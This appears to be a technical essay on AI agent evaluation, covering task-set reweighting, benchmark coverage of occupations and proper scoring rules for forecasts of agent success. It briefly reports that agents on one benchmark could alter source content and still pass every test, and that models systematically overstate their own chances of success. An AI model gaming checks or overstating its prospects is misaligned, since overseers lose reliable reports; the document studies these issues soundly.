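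She therefore needs an outside source. Occupational surveys and employment statistics describe the work people are paid to do, and usage logs show what people ask AI systems to do. *Working with AI* (2025) sorts conversations with an AI system into the work activities listed in the O\*NET database. The paper names Anthropic's Economic Index and Google's AI & Economy ATLAS as similar studies of Claude and Gemini.

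These sources describe different populations. An employment survey includes work that nobody would give to a language model. A usage log leaves out work that people don't yet trust AI with, which may be the work a company wants to know about. Logs can also count the same work many times. Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, report that nearly two-thirds of high-use prompts in Anthropic's data concern technical assistance, although 88% of employees who use AI at work have non-technical jobs. They suggest that developers may send more prompts for each piece of work.

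If several mixes are plausible, the evaluator can report a score for each. Hait did this for 15 models on MMLU. The best model scored 79.7% with equal weight on every subject, 79.6% with weights proportional to the number of questions, and 77.6% with extra weight on scientific subjects. The models ranked in the same order under all three mixes. This is weak evidence that the mix doesn't matter, because the three mixes were deliberately similar.

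### Success rates within a group

Weighting each group by its correct share gives an accurate pass rate only if the agent succeeds at the same rate on the sampled and unsampled tasks within each group. Suppose the sampled fuzzy tasks are all only mildly fuzzy, and the agent passes half of them but only 30% of all fuzzy tasks. The weighted pass rate would then be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68 instead of 0.60. Weighting would remove only the bias from the number of fuzzy tasks in the sample.

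*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) uses a formal version of this condition, known as covariate shift. The test and actual use may differ in how often each kind of task occurs, but the distribution of results for a given kind must be the same in both.

Whether this is plausible depends on how the evaluator defines the groups. Ideally, she would use a sufficient attribute, meaning one that captures everything that makes a task hard, apart from random noise. Time-horizon studies use human completion time. If human time were sufficient, a clean two-hour problem and a fuzzy one would have the same success rate, and the evaluator could fill her two-hour group with whatever tasks were easiest to collect.

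Matching a task set to its target population on human completion time alone is probably not enough. On METR's tasks, agents did worse on messy tasks than on clean ones of the same length. So if an evaluator matches the population's distribution of task lengths perfectly, but her filters favour clean tasks at every length, she will still overestimate the agent's success rate.

An evaluator can test whether weighting by one attribute is enough by checking whether any other feature still predicts success among tasks with the same value of that attribute. The test works only if the other feature varies among those tasks. If all her two-hour tasks are clean, she cannot tell from them how much fuzziness matters.

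### Why price did not work

SWE-Lancer records what the client paid for each freelance job. METR reports that the success rate of OpenAI's o1 on these jobs was not significantly correlated with their price range, although price seems like a natural alternative to human time because freelancers should charge more for work that takes longer. The result surprised METR because the jobs seem to require skills similar to those in other realistic software benchmarks, where longer tasks are harder for agents.

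METR therefore advises against calculating a "task value horizon", the price at which an agent succeeds half the time. It suggests reporting the share of the money earned or a plain average instead. In a later note, METR still had no explanation for the result. One possible explanation is that price depends heavily on how urgent or valuable the job is to the client, which doesn't necessarily make the programming harder.

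Video length has a similar problem. On a benchmark of questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop for such a large increase in length. METR suspects that answering a question about a longer video does not take many more steps.

Price can still be a good weight for the target population. A company that wants to know what share of its freelance budget an agent could earn should weight jobs by price, whether or not expensive jobs are harder. If success is unrelated to price, the weighted and unweighted pass rates will be about the same on average. But a task set that matches the population's mix of prices may not match its mix of difficulties.

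### Recording several attributes

No single attribute is likely to be enough, so evaluators can record several for each task. These could include the cost of human labour, how long the task takes from start to finish in a real workplace, the value of the result, and how much information a person had to give an AI system when they did the task together. Evaluators can then check which attributes predict success and look for kinds of task where the predictions are wrong.

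*Agent psychometrics* (2026) used a language model to rate coding tasks on 15 such features, then used the ratings to predict agents' results on new tasks. On every benchmark, the predictions were significantly better than assuming that the agent would succeed at its average rate. The features are therefore related to difficulty, but the comparison does not establish how much information they add beyond human completion time.

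Measuring tasks by the combined cost of human and AI labour has some practical advantages over measuring them by human time alone. Few people want to spend days on a programming task without AI assistance, and a cost measure lets them work as they normally would. It can also include several people's work and count an expert's hour as more expensive than a beginner's. But the price of AI labour falls, so the same task gets cheaper from year to year. Evaluators could keep separate task sets for different dates, each using the costs at that date.

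More attributes also make weighting harder. Five attributes with three levels each give 243 combinations, more than the 228 tasks in METR's suite, so some combinations would have no tasks. The evaluator would also need to know how common each combination is in real work. People have a rough idea of how long tasks take, but hardly anyone could estimate the share of work that takes two hours, costs $500, has an unclear goal and requires a colleague's help.

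### Kinds of task with no examples

If all 100 tasks in the worked example had been clean, the evaluator would have had no fuzzy results to multiply by 4. A fuzzy task's inclusion probability would have been zero, so its weight would have been 1/0, which is undefined. Her expected score would have been 0.80 whatever weights she chose.

She could still put bounds on the population average. Clean tasks contribute 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to it, and fuzzy tasks contribute between 0 and 0.40. If she knows the success rate on clean tasks exactly, the average must lie between 0.48 and 0.88. To narrow this range, she has to test some fuzzy tasks or assume something about them. Otherwise, she should report the 0.80 as a result for clean tasks only.

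Weighting cannot correct a faulty grading rule either, and giving the affected task more weight increases the error's effect on the overall score. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 public tasks from APEX-SWE, a software benchmark. On 13 of them, an agent could alter established content from the source data and still pass every test.

### How much real work benchmarks cover

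Several recent studies map benchmarks to occupations or actual usage and find many groups with few or no tasks. The broadest, *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026), examined 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks. It used a language model to match a sample of the tasks to the occupations and work activities in O\*NET, and 90 of the matches were checked by hand.

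Together, the benchmarks covered 56.5% of work domains and 85.4% of skills. These figures correspond to 13 of O\*NET's 23 job families and 35 of its 41 general work activities. Coverage varied a lot between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Work domains covered | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 47.8% | 58.5% |
| Terminal Bench | 39.1% | 29.3% |
| OSWorld | 30.4% | 46.3% |
| SWE-bench | 13.0% | 17.1% |
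| SWE-Lancer | 8.7% | 12.2% |

A domain counts as covered if it has just one matching task, so these percentages are a poor guide to the mix of tasks. Most of the benchmark effort goes into computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management makes up 1.4% of the examples, architecture and engineering 0.7%, and law 0.3%, although at least 70% of the work in each of these fields is digital. A random sample of 1,000 examples would include about three on legal work. An evaluator could weight those three heavily, but her estimate for a population with a lot of legal work would then depend mostly on them.

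*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) used the same 41 work activities but found much lower coverage. Only 24 were covered by any of the 452 benchmarks in its catalogue. The other 17 were physical and managerial activities such as operating vehicles, coaching, negotiating and staffing. Hudson's system gives no score to areas of banking that depend entirely on uncovered activities, which keeps the gaps visible.

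The two studies' coverage figures probably differ because Hudson assigned whole benchmarks to activities, while Wang and colleagues matched individual tasks and included simulations of physical and social situations. Coverage therefore depends on how generously researchers match tasks to work.

Usage data show a different gap. Miller and Tang studied the 100 most common tasks in a dataset of more than four million Claude prompts. These tasks made up about half of all usage. Reviewing work, such as checking documents for errors or suggesting improvements, was relevant to 58.9% of this usage, but Miller and Tang found no widely adopted benchmark for it as of mid-2025. The benchmarks that AI companies commonly reported covered only three of the six capabilities in the study.

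A task set may include many items for an occupation but cover only some of its work activities. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), 114 benchmark items relate to economists, but they cover only 2 of the 10 work activities the study classes as relevant to the occupation. Those items may give a precise estimate for the two activities, but reweighting them cannot provide evidence about the other eight.

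## Scoring a forecast for a single task

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a per-task forecast f and the outcome y (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) into a number. That number can be a reward or a penalty. The Brier score is a penalty, so lower is better.

The scoring formula can change what forecasters report. Writing at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950) observed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to analyse the weather, so forecasters may end up "playing the system" and predicting something they do not expect. The same can happen with a statistical model, because training it to minimise a score produces whatever forecasts minimise that score, even if they differ from the best estimates of the probabilities.

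Suppose a forecaster believes the agent will pass the task with probability p. Her expected score is the average of her scores for a pass and a fail, weighted by p and 1 − p. A scoring rule is proper if no other forecast gives her a better expected score than p does. It is strictly proper if every other forecast gives her a worse one.

### The Brier score

For one task, the Brier score is (f − y)². The penalty is (1 − f)² if the agent passes and f² if it fails, so the expected penalty is

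p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p − 2pf + f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) comes from the randomness of the run, and the forecaster can't change it. The term (f − p)² is zero when f = p and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) uses this proof to justify scoring AI forecasting agents by the Brier score instead of by their trading profits, which also depend on how much an agent bets and when.

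If p is 0.7, an honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21. The expected score rises to 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25 for a forecast of 0.9, and to 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30 for a forecast of 1.0.

On any single run, however, the overconfident forecast of 0.9 will probably score better than the forecast of 0.7. If the agent passes, they score 0.01 and 0.09 respectively. If it fails, they score 0.81 and 0.49. The agent passes 70% of the time, so the overconfident forecast scores better on seven runs out of ten, but its average score is worse because the gap between the two scores is much larger when the agent fails.

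Brier's original 1950 formula adds the squared errors for both possible outcomes. If a forecaster gives a pass a probability of 0.7 and a fail 0.3, and the agent passes, the score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18. The modern version counts only the squared error for a pass, which gives 0.09. The two squared errors are always equal, so the original score is exactly twice the modern one and runs from 0 to 2. Brier scores from different publications are directly comparable only if they use the same version.

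### Why absolute error fails

It may seem simpler to skip the squaring and use the absolute error, the distance between f and y. Its expected value is

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f = p + (1 − 2p)f

The expected absolute error is a straight line in f, so the forecaster minimises it by saying 1 if p is above 0.5 and 0 if p is below 0.5. When p is 0.7, for example, her expected absolute error is 0.42 if she honestly says 0.7, but 0.30 if she falsely says 1.

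Gneiting and Raftery (2005) show in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the standard account of the theory, that the linear score is improper for the same reason. The linear score is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, which for a pass-or-fail task is one minus the absolute error.

Forecasters who minimise their absolute error will forecast 1 for a task with a success probability of 0.55 and also for one with 0.99. This is a serious problem for a manager who delegates only tasks with a success probability of at least 0.98, because she can't tell which of the two to delegate.

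### The log score

The main alternative to the Brier score is the log score, which is −ln f if the agent passes and −ln(1 − f) if it fails. In other words, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The expected penalty is −p ln f − (1 − p) ln(1 − f), and its slope is

(1 − p)/(1 − f) − p/f

The slope is negative when f is below p and positive when f is above it, so the expected penalty is smallest at f = p and the log score is strictly proper too. For a task with a success probability of 0.7, the expected penalties are:

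| Forecast | Absolute error | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

If the true probability that a model solves a task is 0.7, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 are both wrong by 0.2 and have the same expected Brier score. The forecast of 0.9 has a worse expected log score because it is closer to certainty, where the log score penalizes errors of the same size more heavily.

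The two rules differ most when a confident forecast turns out to be wrong. If the agent fails the task, the penalties are:

| Forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

Raising the forecast probability of success from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the stated chance of failure tenfold. If the task then fails, this adds only 0.018 to the Brier penalty, which can never exceed 1, but 2.30 to the log penalty. Each further tenfold cut adds another 2.30 to the log penalty.

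### How to construct a proper scoring rule

Gneiting and Raftery prove that, under mild technical conditions, every proper scoring rule comes from a convex function, one whose graph curves upwards like a bowl. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, give the version for penalties. If φ is the function and φ′ its slope, the penalty is

φ(y) − φ(f) − φ′(f)(y − f)

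On a graph of φ, the penalty is the vertical gap between the curve and its tangent at f, measured at the outcome, 0 or 1. If φ(x) = x², the formula simplifies to (y − f)², the Brier score. If φ(x) = x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x), it gives the log score.

The picture also shows why such rules are proper. If p is the forecaster's true probability, her expected penalty is a constant minus the height at p of the tangent drawn at her forecast. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve, so this height is at most φ(p). She reaches φ(p) by forecasting p, and if the curve has no straight stretches, no other forecast does as well.

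### Scores as the cost of bad decisions

Each of the infinitely many convex functions defines a proper scoring rule, so propriety alone doesn't determine which rule to use. A more practical way to compare the rules is by how much a wrong forecast harms the people who act on it.

As before, a manager should delegate when the success probability exceeds the threshold t = L/(G + L), where G is the gain from a success and L the loss from an unnoticed failure. In units where G + L = 1, she loses t if she delegates a task that the agent fails, and misses a gain of 1 − t if she keeps a task that the agent would have passed.

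If many managers, with thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1, all use a forecast of 0.7 for a task that the agent then fails, those with thresholds below 0.7 delegate the task and each lose their threshold, t. The others lose nothing. The average loss across all managers is the integral of t from 0 to 0.7, or 0.7²/2 = 0.245, which is half the Brier score of 0.49. If the agent passes, the managers with thresholds above 0.7 miss out on a gain, and the average loss is 0.3²/2 = 0.045, again half the Brier score.

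The Brier score therefore measures, apart from the factor of two, the average loss from acting on a forecast when every threshold is equally likely. Gneiting and Raftery describe the statistician Mark Schervish's general result that proper scoring rules correspond to different ways of weighting the thresholds. The log score gives a threshold t the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 0.98 counts about 13 times as much as one of 0.5. A rule is strictly proper if it gives some weight to every range of thresholds, however narrow.

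For the manager with a 98% threshold, neither weighting is ideal. Only 2% of the Brier score's weight lies on thresholds above 0.98, and most of the score reflects decisions she will never face. An evaluator who knew her exact threshold could add up the losses from her mistakes instead. That rule would be proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts of 0.5 and 0.97 lead her to the same decision and so get the same score.

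Often the evaluator knows only a plausible range. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, propose averaging the costs over only that range. To do this, the evaluator moves any forecast outside the range to the nearest end of the range, calculates the Brier score, subtracts an amount that depends only on the outcome, and rescales the result.

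Flores and colleagues tested the idea on predictions of breast cancer, and their results show that a forecaster who is poor overall can be the right choice for a particular decision. Guidelines disagree about how high a woman's risk should be before doctors offer her a preventive drug, recommending thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. They trained one model for a threshold of 2%. Its ordinary Brier score was 0.0415, far worse than the 0.0263 of three other models. But over the range of thresholds that doctors use, its score was the best of the four, at 0.000545 against 0.000662.

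### Choosing between Brier and log

Different strictly proper rules can rank the same forecasters differently. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared solar flare forecasts from several institutions. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better average Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but its average log score was infinite, while Trinity's was 0.587. A single forecast of 0% or 100% that turns out to be wrong makes the average log score infinite.

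The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, rejected the log score because he thought it unacceptable to treat a forecast of zero for something extremely improbable as an "unforgivable sin".

Faulty grading makes this objection stronger for AI evaluations. Even careful evaluators have some broken tasks, so some recorded failures will be grading errors. Suppose an agent solves every task, but the grading rule wrongly rejects 2% of its solutions. A forecaster who always says 0.9999 is almost exactly right about the agent, and one who always says 0.9 is much too cautious. The cautious forecaster still gets the better average log score (0.15 against 0.18, where lower is better), but the Brier score favors the more accurate forecaster, with an average of 0.020 against 0.026.

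Under either rule, the best forecast in this example would be 0.98, the probability of a recorded pass. But a forecaster who has studied the agent may know nothing about the grader's faults. Under the Brier score, each fault adds at most 1 to her penalty.

Evaluators can also cap the log score's penalty at 4.61 by moving forecasts above 0.99 down to 0.99 and those below 0.01 up to 0.01 before scoring. The rule remains proper but is no longer strictly proper, because it gives forecasts of 0.99 and 0.999 the same score.

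Losing that distinction matters when small probabilities have serious consequences. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of breaking into a well-defended computer network, and a forecaster puts it at 0.1%. She would expect one break-in per thousand attempts, when there would be about ten. Her error adds only 0.000081 to her expected Brier score. Forecasting 0.6 for an ordinary task with a success probability of 0.5 adds 0.01, or 123 times as much. Under the log score, the dangerous underestimate adds 0.014 and the ordinary error adds 0.020, which are similar amounts. If a task set contains both kinds of task, the Brier score could easily hide the dangerous mistake.

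Even under the log score, an evaluator would need results on roughly 1,100 independent tasks of this kind to show that an honest 1% forecast beats one of 0.1% by an average of two standard errors. Under the Brier score, she would need about 2,000. Few evaluators could run even 1,100 realistic attacks.

The Brier score is therefore the safer default for ordinary automatically graded work, where some labels are bound to be wrong and most decisions don't depend on the difference between 99% and 99.9%. The log score is better for rare and dangerous capabilities, if someone checks surprising outcomes by hand. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) uses the log score as its default for AI agents and also reports the Brier score.

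An evaluator can also plot the average loss at each threshold instead of picking one scoring rule. A forecaster with lower average loss at every threshold is better under every proper scoring rule. In the solar flare data, Trinity's forecasts were better for thresholds up to about 0.3 and the Korean agency's were better above 0.5, so the choice between them depends on how the user wants to use the forecasts.

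### Accuracy at a threshold

Many researchers evaluate predictions with measures that don't test the stated probabilities. The most common is accuracy, where the evaluator treats a forecast above 0.5 as predicting a pass and one below 0.5 as predicting a failure, then counts the correct predictions. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers that evaluated pass-or-fail predictions reported accuracy. Fewer than 15% used the Brier score, the log score or a similar rule.

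If the agent's success probability is 0.7, forecasts of 0.51, 0.7 and 0.99 all have an expected accuracy of 70%. Accuracy is technically proper, because an honest forecast never has a worse expected score than another, but it gives the forecaster no reason to prefer 0.7 to 0.99. Flores and colleagues show that accuracy measures the losses from decisions only when delegating a task that the agent fails is exactly as bad as keeping one that it would have passed. This is far from true for the manager with the 98% threshold.

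### AUC

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well forecasts rank runs. It is the chance that a randomly chosen run that passed had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen run that failed, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. *Agent psychometrics* uses AUC for its predictions on coding tasks because the metric needs no fixed threshold and is robust to large imbalances between passes and failures.

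AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it stays the same if their values change but their order doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives four tasks probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and the agent passes the first two. Her AUC is 1 and her average Brier score is 0.06. If she had divided every forecast by ten, her AUC would still be 1, but her Brier score would be 0.42. A manager who believed those lower forecasts would probably not have given the agent any of the four tasks.

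AUC can also be low when the forecasts are perfect. If an agent passes every task with probability 0.5, the best possible forecast is 0.5 for every task. All the forecasts are tied, so the AUC is 0.5, the same as for a forecaster who says 0.99 every time.

Raghu and colleagues found a large gap of this kind. They ran an agent built on Google's Gemma 4 31B on Tau2-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, and asked it at each step how likely it was to succeed. Most of its answers were close to 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. They then used a fitted curve to recalibrate each answer into a more realistic probability. This changed the AUC by only 0.010 but improved the average log score by 5.67. The size of that improvement probably depends on how the researchers capped forecasts of exactly 1, which would otherwise have made the log score infinite. Before recalibration, the agent's forecasts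 were far worse than stating the overall success rate every time, and a manager who took them at face value would have delegated far too much. After recalibration, they were very slightly better than stating the overall rate.

AUC is useful for signals that are not probabilities, such as consistency scores, which must be converted into probabilities before a Brier score can be calculated. *GraphACM* (2026) measures how consistently an agent acts and uses this to predict whether it will succeed at a task at least half the time. This measure had an average AUC of 0.811, compared with 0.769 for the models' stated confidence. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) calculates AUC from models' raw ratings of their own work and tests calibration on probabilities derived from those ratings.

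Ranking is also enough when the number of tasks to delegate is fixed. If a company can run an agent on only 20 of its 100 tasks, it should choose the 20 with the highest forecasts, and dividing all the forecasts by ten would not change the choice. Flores and colleagues consider AUC appropriate for such decisions when the number varies or isn't known in advance. The company can't tell from the ranking alone, though, whether all 20 tasks are worth delegating.

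In 2009, the statistician David Hand identified a further flaw in AUC that matters for independent decisions about each task. If the forecasts are calibrated, AUC amounts to an average loss across decision thresholds, with weights that depend on the forecaster's own forecasts. AUC therefore applies different standards to different forecasters, although the harm to the manager from a missed success or an unnoticed failure doesn't depend on who made the forecast.

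## Reading an average score over a task set

A forecaster who gives a probability for every task in a set gets one Brier score per task, and evaluators usually report the average. An average of 0.22, for example, could come from a good forecaster of an erratic agent or a bad forecaster of a predictable one. To tell which, the evaluator has to split the average into its components and compare it with the scores of simpler forecasts on the same tasks.

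### Calibration error, resolution and outcome variance

In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the average Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + outcome variance

To calculate them, the evaluator puts all tasks with the same forecast into one group. Group k contains nₖ of the n tasks, its forecast is fₖ, and the agent passes a share rₖ of it. The pass rate over the whole set is ȳ. Then

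Calibration error = sum over the groups of (nₖ/n)(fₖ − rₖ)²

Resolution = sum over the groups of (nₖ/n)(rₖ − ȳ)²

Outcome variance = ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The calibration error is zero if the agent passes 80% of the tasks forecast at 0.8, 20% of those forecast at 0.2, and so on. Resolution, which lowers the score, is high if the forecasts separate tasks the agent usually passes from tasks it usually fails. The outcome variance depends only on the pass rate, so the forecaster cannot change it.

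Suppose a forecaster gives five tasks a probability of 0.8 and five others 0.2:

| Forecast | Tasks | Passed | Pass rate | (fₖ − rₖ)² | (rₖ − ȳ)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The overall pass rate is 0.4. The calibration error is 0.02, the resolution is 0.04 and the outcome variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which gives a Brier score of 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22. Scoring the tasks one by one also gives an average of 0.22, because the seven tasks that went the way the forecaster expected score 0.04 each and the other three score 0.64 each.

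Murphy's derivation was long, but Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition* gets the same parts by comparing three sets of forecasts. The original forecasts score 0.22. If the forecaster had replaced each forecast with its group's pass rate, for example 0.6 instead of 0.8, she would have scored 0.20. A constant forecast of 0.4 would have scored 0.24. The calibration error is 0.02, the difference between the original and recalibrated scores, and the resolution is 0.04, the difference between the constant and recalibrated scores.

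This works because the average squared error within a group is (fₖ − rₖ)² + rₖ(1 − rₖ). Recalibrating removes the first term and leaves the second, which no single forecast for the whole group can reduce.

The two parts that the forecaster controls need different remedies. If outcomes she forecasts at 0.8 reliably happen 60% of the time, a manager can read her 0.8 as 0.6. If her forecasts don't separate easy tasks from hard ones, relabelling them won't help, and she needs better information about the tasks.

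A low calibration error is not enough to make forecasts useful. Someone who forecasts the overall pass rate for every task has a calibration error of zero and a resolution of zero. *Beyond Confidence* reports a mild version of this in a study that turned language models' ratings of their own work into estimates of success. The estimates based on how pleasant a task was had a low calibration error, but only because they stayed close to the average.

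*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the decomposition to strictly proper scores in general, including the log score. Meteorologists call the calibration error "reliability", which is confusing because a lower value is better.

### Small groups

Ten tasks can illustrate the arithmetic, but they are far too few to judge a forecaster. If the agent's true success probability were 0.8 on each of the first five tasks, it would still pass three or fewer of them about 26% of the time. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave five tasks 0.8 and five tasks 0.2 would average a calibration error of 0.032, which is more than the 0.02 in the example.

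Chance also inflates resolution. If you split the same ten results at random into two groups of five, more than half of the possible splits would give a resolution of at least 0.04.

The problem is worse when every task gets a different forecast. Suppose an agent has a 0.5 probability of passing each task, and a forecaster who knows this adds a meaningless third decimal, forecasting 0.501 for one task, 0.498 for the next, and so on. Each group then contains one task, with a pass rate of 0 or 1. If the agent passes half the tasks, the formulas give a calibration error of about 0.25, even though the forecasts are well calibrated. They also give a resolution of 0.25, the value for perfect separation of passes from failures, even though the forecasts carry no information about which tasks the agent will pass.

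Evaluators therefore usually sort forecasts into a few bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and treat each bin as a group. The calculation then replaces each forecast with its bin's average, so if the forecasts within a bin differ, the three parts no longer add up exactly to the Brier score. Siegert avoids this mismatch by calculating the parts as differences between scores. This also lets evaluators recalibrate with a smooth curve, which is less likely than bins to fit noise when there are many different forecasts.

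### Baselines

The outcome variance is also the score of a constant forecast, one that gives every task the overall pass rate, which makes it a natural baseline. This baseline varies a lot between task sets. It is 0.25 on a set that the agent passes half the time, and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 on a set that the agent passes 95% of the time.

Raw scores from different task sets are therefore not comparable. A forecaster who scores 0.20 on the 50% set did better than the constant forecast for that set, while one who scores 0.06 on the 95% set did worse than the constant forecast there, despite having a much better raw score.

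The usual correction is the skill score:

Skill score = 1 − (Brier score / Brier score of the baseline)

A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, one that matches the baseline gets 0, and one that does worse than the baseline gets a negative score. In the ten-task example, the skill score is 1 − 0.22/0.24 ≈ 0.083. The two forecasters in the last paragraph get −0.26 and 0.20.

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three language models to estimate their chance of completing each of 100 command-line tasks before starting, then gave each model up to 32 attempts per task. GLM-5.2 is a large model and the other two are small. The table below shows the Brier scores and pass rates from the paper. The other columns follow from those figures and the models' average overconfidence, which was 13, 22 and 38 percentage points.

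| Model | Pass rate | Brier score | Constant forecast at the pass rate | Skill score | Constant forecast with the model's overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 0.21 | 0.198 | −0.06 | 0.215 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 0.30 | 0.247 | −0.21 | 0.296 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 0.40 | 0.244 | −0.64 | 0.388 |

All three models scored worse than they would have by forecasting their own pass rate for every task. The comparison is slightly unfair, since nobody knows the exact pass rate in advance, but someone who had already run a model on similar tasks would know it roughly.

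The last column shows the score of a forecaster who gives every task the same probability, which is too high by the model's average overconfidence. This score is close to the actual Brier score in every row. General overconfidence therefore accounts for nearly all of the shortfall, and the variation in forecasts between tasks did little or nothing to improve the scores.

Better calibration, which Suvarna and colleagues infer from GLM-5.2's lower Brier score, explains only part of its lead over Tmax-9B. GLM-5.2 was less overconfident, but more than half of the lead comes from the baseline, because GLM-5.2 passes more often and its results are therefore easier to forecast.

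The baseline also changes when the same model attempts a different task set. Qwen3.5-9B passes only 21.6% of tasks in the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, so a constant forecast would score 0.169 there. A score of 0.20 would be worse than that, although it would beat the constant forecast on the first set.

### Choosing a baseline

A skill score is only as informative as its baseline. Suppose an agent passes 90% of short tasks and 10% of long ones, and a set contains equal numbers of each. Forecasting the overall pass rate of 50% for every task scores 0.25, and a forecaster who scores 0.12 has a skill score of 0.52 against that baseline. But forecasting 90% for short tasks and 10% for long ones, using only task length, scores 0.09. Against this second baseline, her skill score is −0.33.

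Siegert makes the same point with forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, scored with a counterpart of the Brier score for continuous quantities. Temperatures were rising, so a prediction based on the previous summer was better than the long-run average. When he used that prediction as the baseline, the forecasts' resolution fell from 0.079 to 0.043 degrees. He recommends choosing as the baseline whatever forecast people would use if the real one were unavailable.

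A score that gave all uninformative forecasts the same result would make it unnecessary to choose a baseline, but Jolliffe and Stephenson prove in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that no proper score averaged over separate forecasts can do this. Under a strictly proper score, the best constant forecast is the true pass rate, and every other constant does worse. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest either requiring a forecaster to beat the best uninformative forecast, or dropping the word "skill" and comparing forecasters in pairs.

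The skill score is also not proper if its baseline is the pass rate of the tasks being scored, because the outcomes then change the denominator too. With two tasks, for example, the score is defined only if one passes and the other fails, so a forecaster who thinks each has a 90% chance of passing would get the best expected skill score by forecasting 0.5 for both. Jolliffe and Stephenson note that the problem disappears as the sample grows, and that it never arises if the baseline comes from other data.

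### The Brier Index

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a forecasting benchmark called ForecastBench, uses another rescaling to make scores easier to read. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

Brier Index = (1 − √(Brier score)) × 100%

On the index, a forecaster who is always certain and right scores 100%, one who always forecasts 0.5 scores 50%, and one who is always certain and wrong scores 0%. The forecasts in the ten-task example score 53%. When the institute introduced the index, superforecasters (people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments) had a Brier score of 0.086 on ForecastBench, or an index of 70.6%. The best AI systems had a Brier score of 0.103, or an index of 67.9%.

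The superforecasters' index of 70.6% is what a forecaster would get by giving a probability of 70.6% to everything that happens and 29.4% to everything that doesn't. It is not the share of questions they got right. A forecaster who gave 51% to everything that happens and 49% to everything that doesn't would be on the right side of 50% every time, but would have an index of only 51%.

The index makes a score easier to read but doesn't compare it with a baseline. On a task set with a 95% pass rate, the constant forecast has an index of 78%, well above the superforecasters' 70.6%. ForecastBench avoids this problem in its own comparisons by adjusting scores for question difficulty, but applying the formula to an agent benchmark without that adjustment does not.

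The index is not strictly proper, although Kučinskas and colleagues write that it is, on the grounds that it always ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. A reader's comment under their post rightly questions this. An honest forecaster has the best expected Brier score, but taking the square root of a random quantity can change which forecast is best on average. For a single forecast, the index is one minus the absolute error, so it rewards false certainty. With hundreds of independent questions, the average Brier score varies little and the incentive to exaggerate nearly vanishes. The evaluator should average the Brier scores before taking the root, though, and never average the indexes of single tasks.

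The square root also turns straight trend lines into curves, so the projected date depends on which score is used. A straight line through the best AI systems' Brier scores reached the superforecasters' level in March 2027, while a straight line through the same systems' Brier Index reached it in May 2027.

### Repeated runs and the noise floor

Even a forecaster who knew every success probability exactly would not get a Brier score of zero. Her expected score is the noise floor, which depends on what the evaluator compares the forecasts with.

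If the evaluator compares each forecast with a single pass or fail, the lowest expected squared error for a task with success probability p is p(1 − p). If she instead compares it with the pass rate over K independent runs, the minimum is p(1 − p)/K. For p = 0.7, the minimum is 0.21 with a single run and 0.021 with ten.

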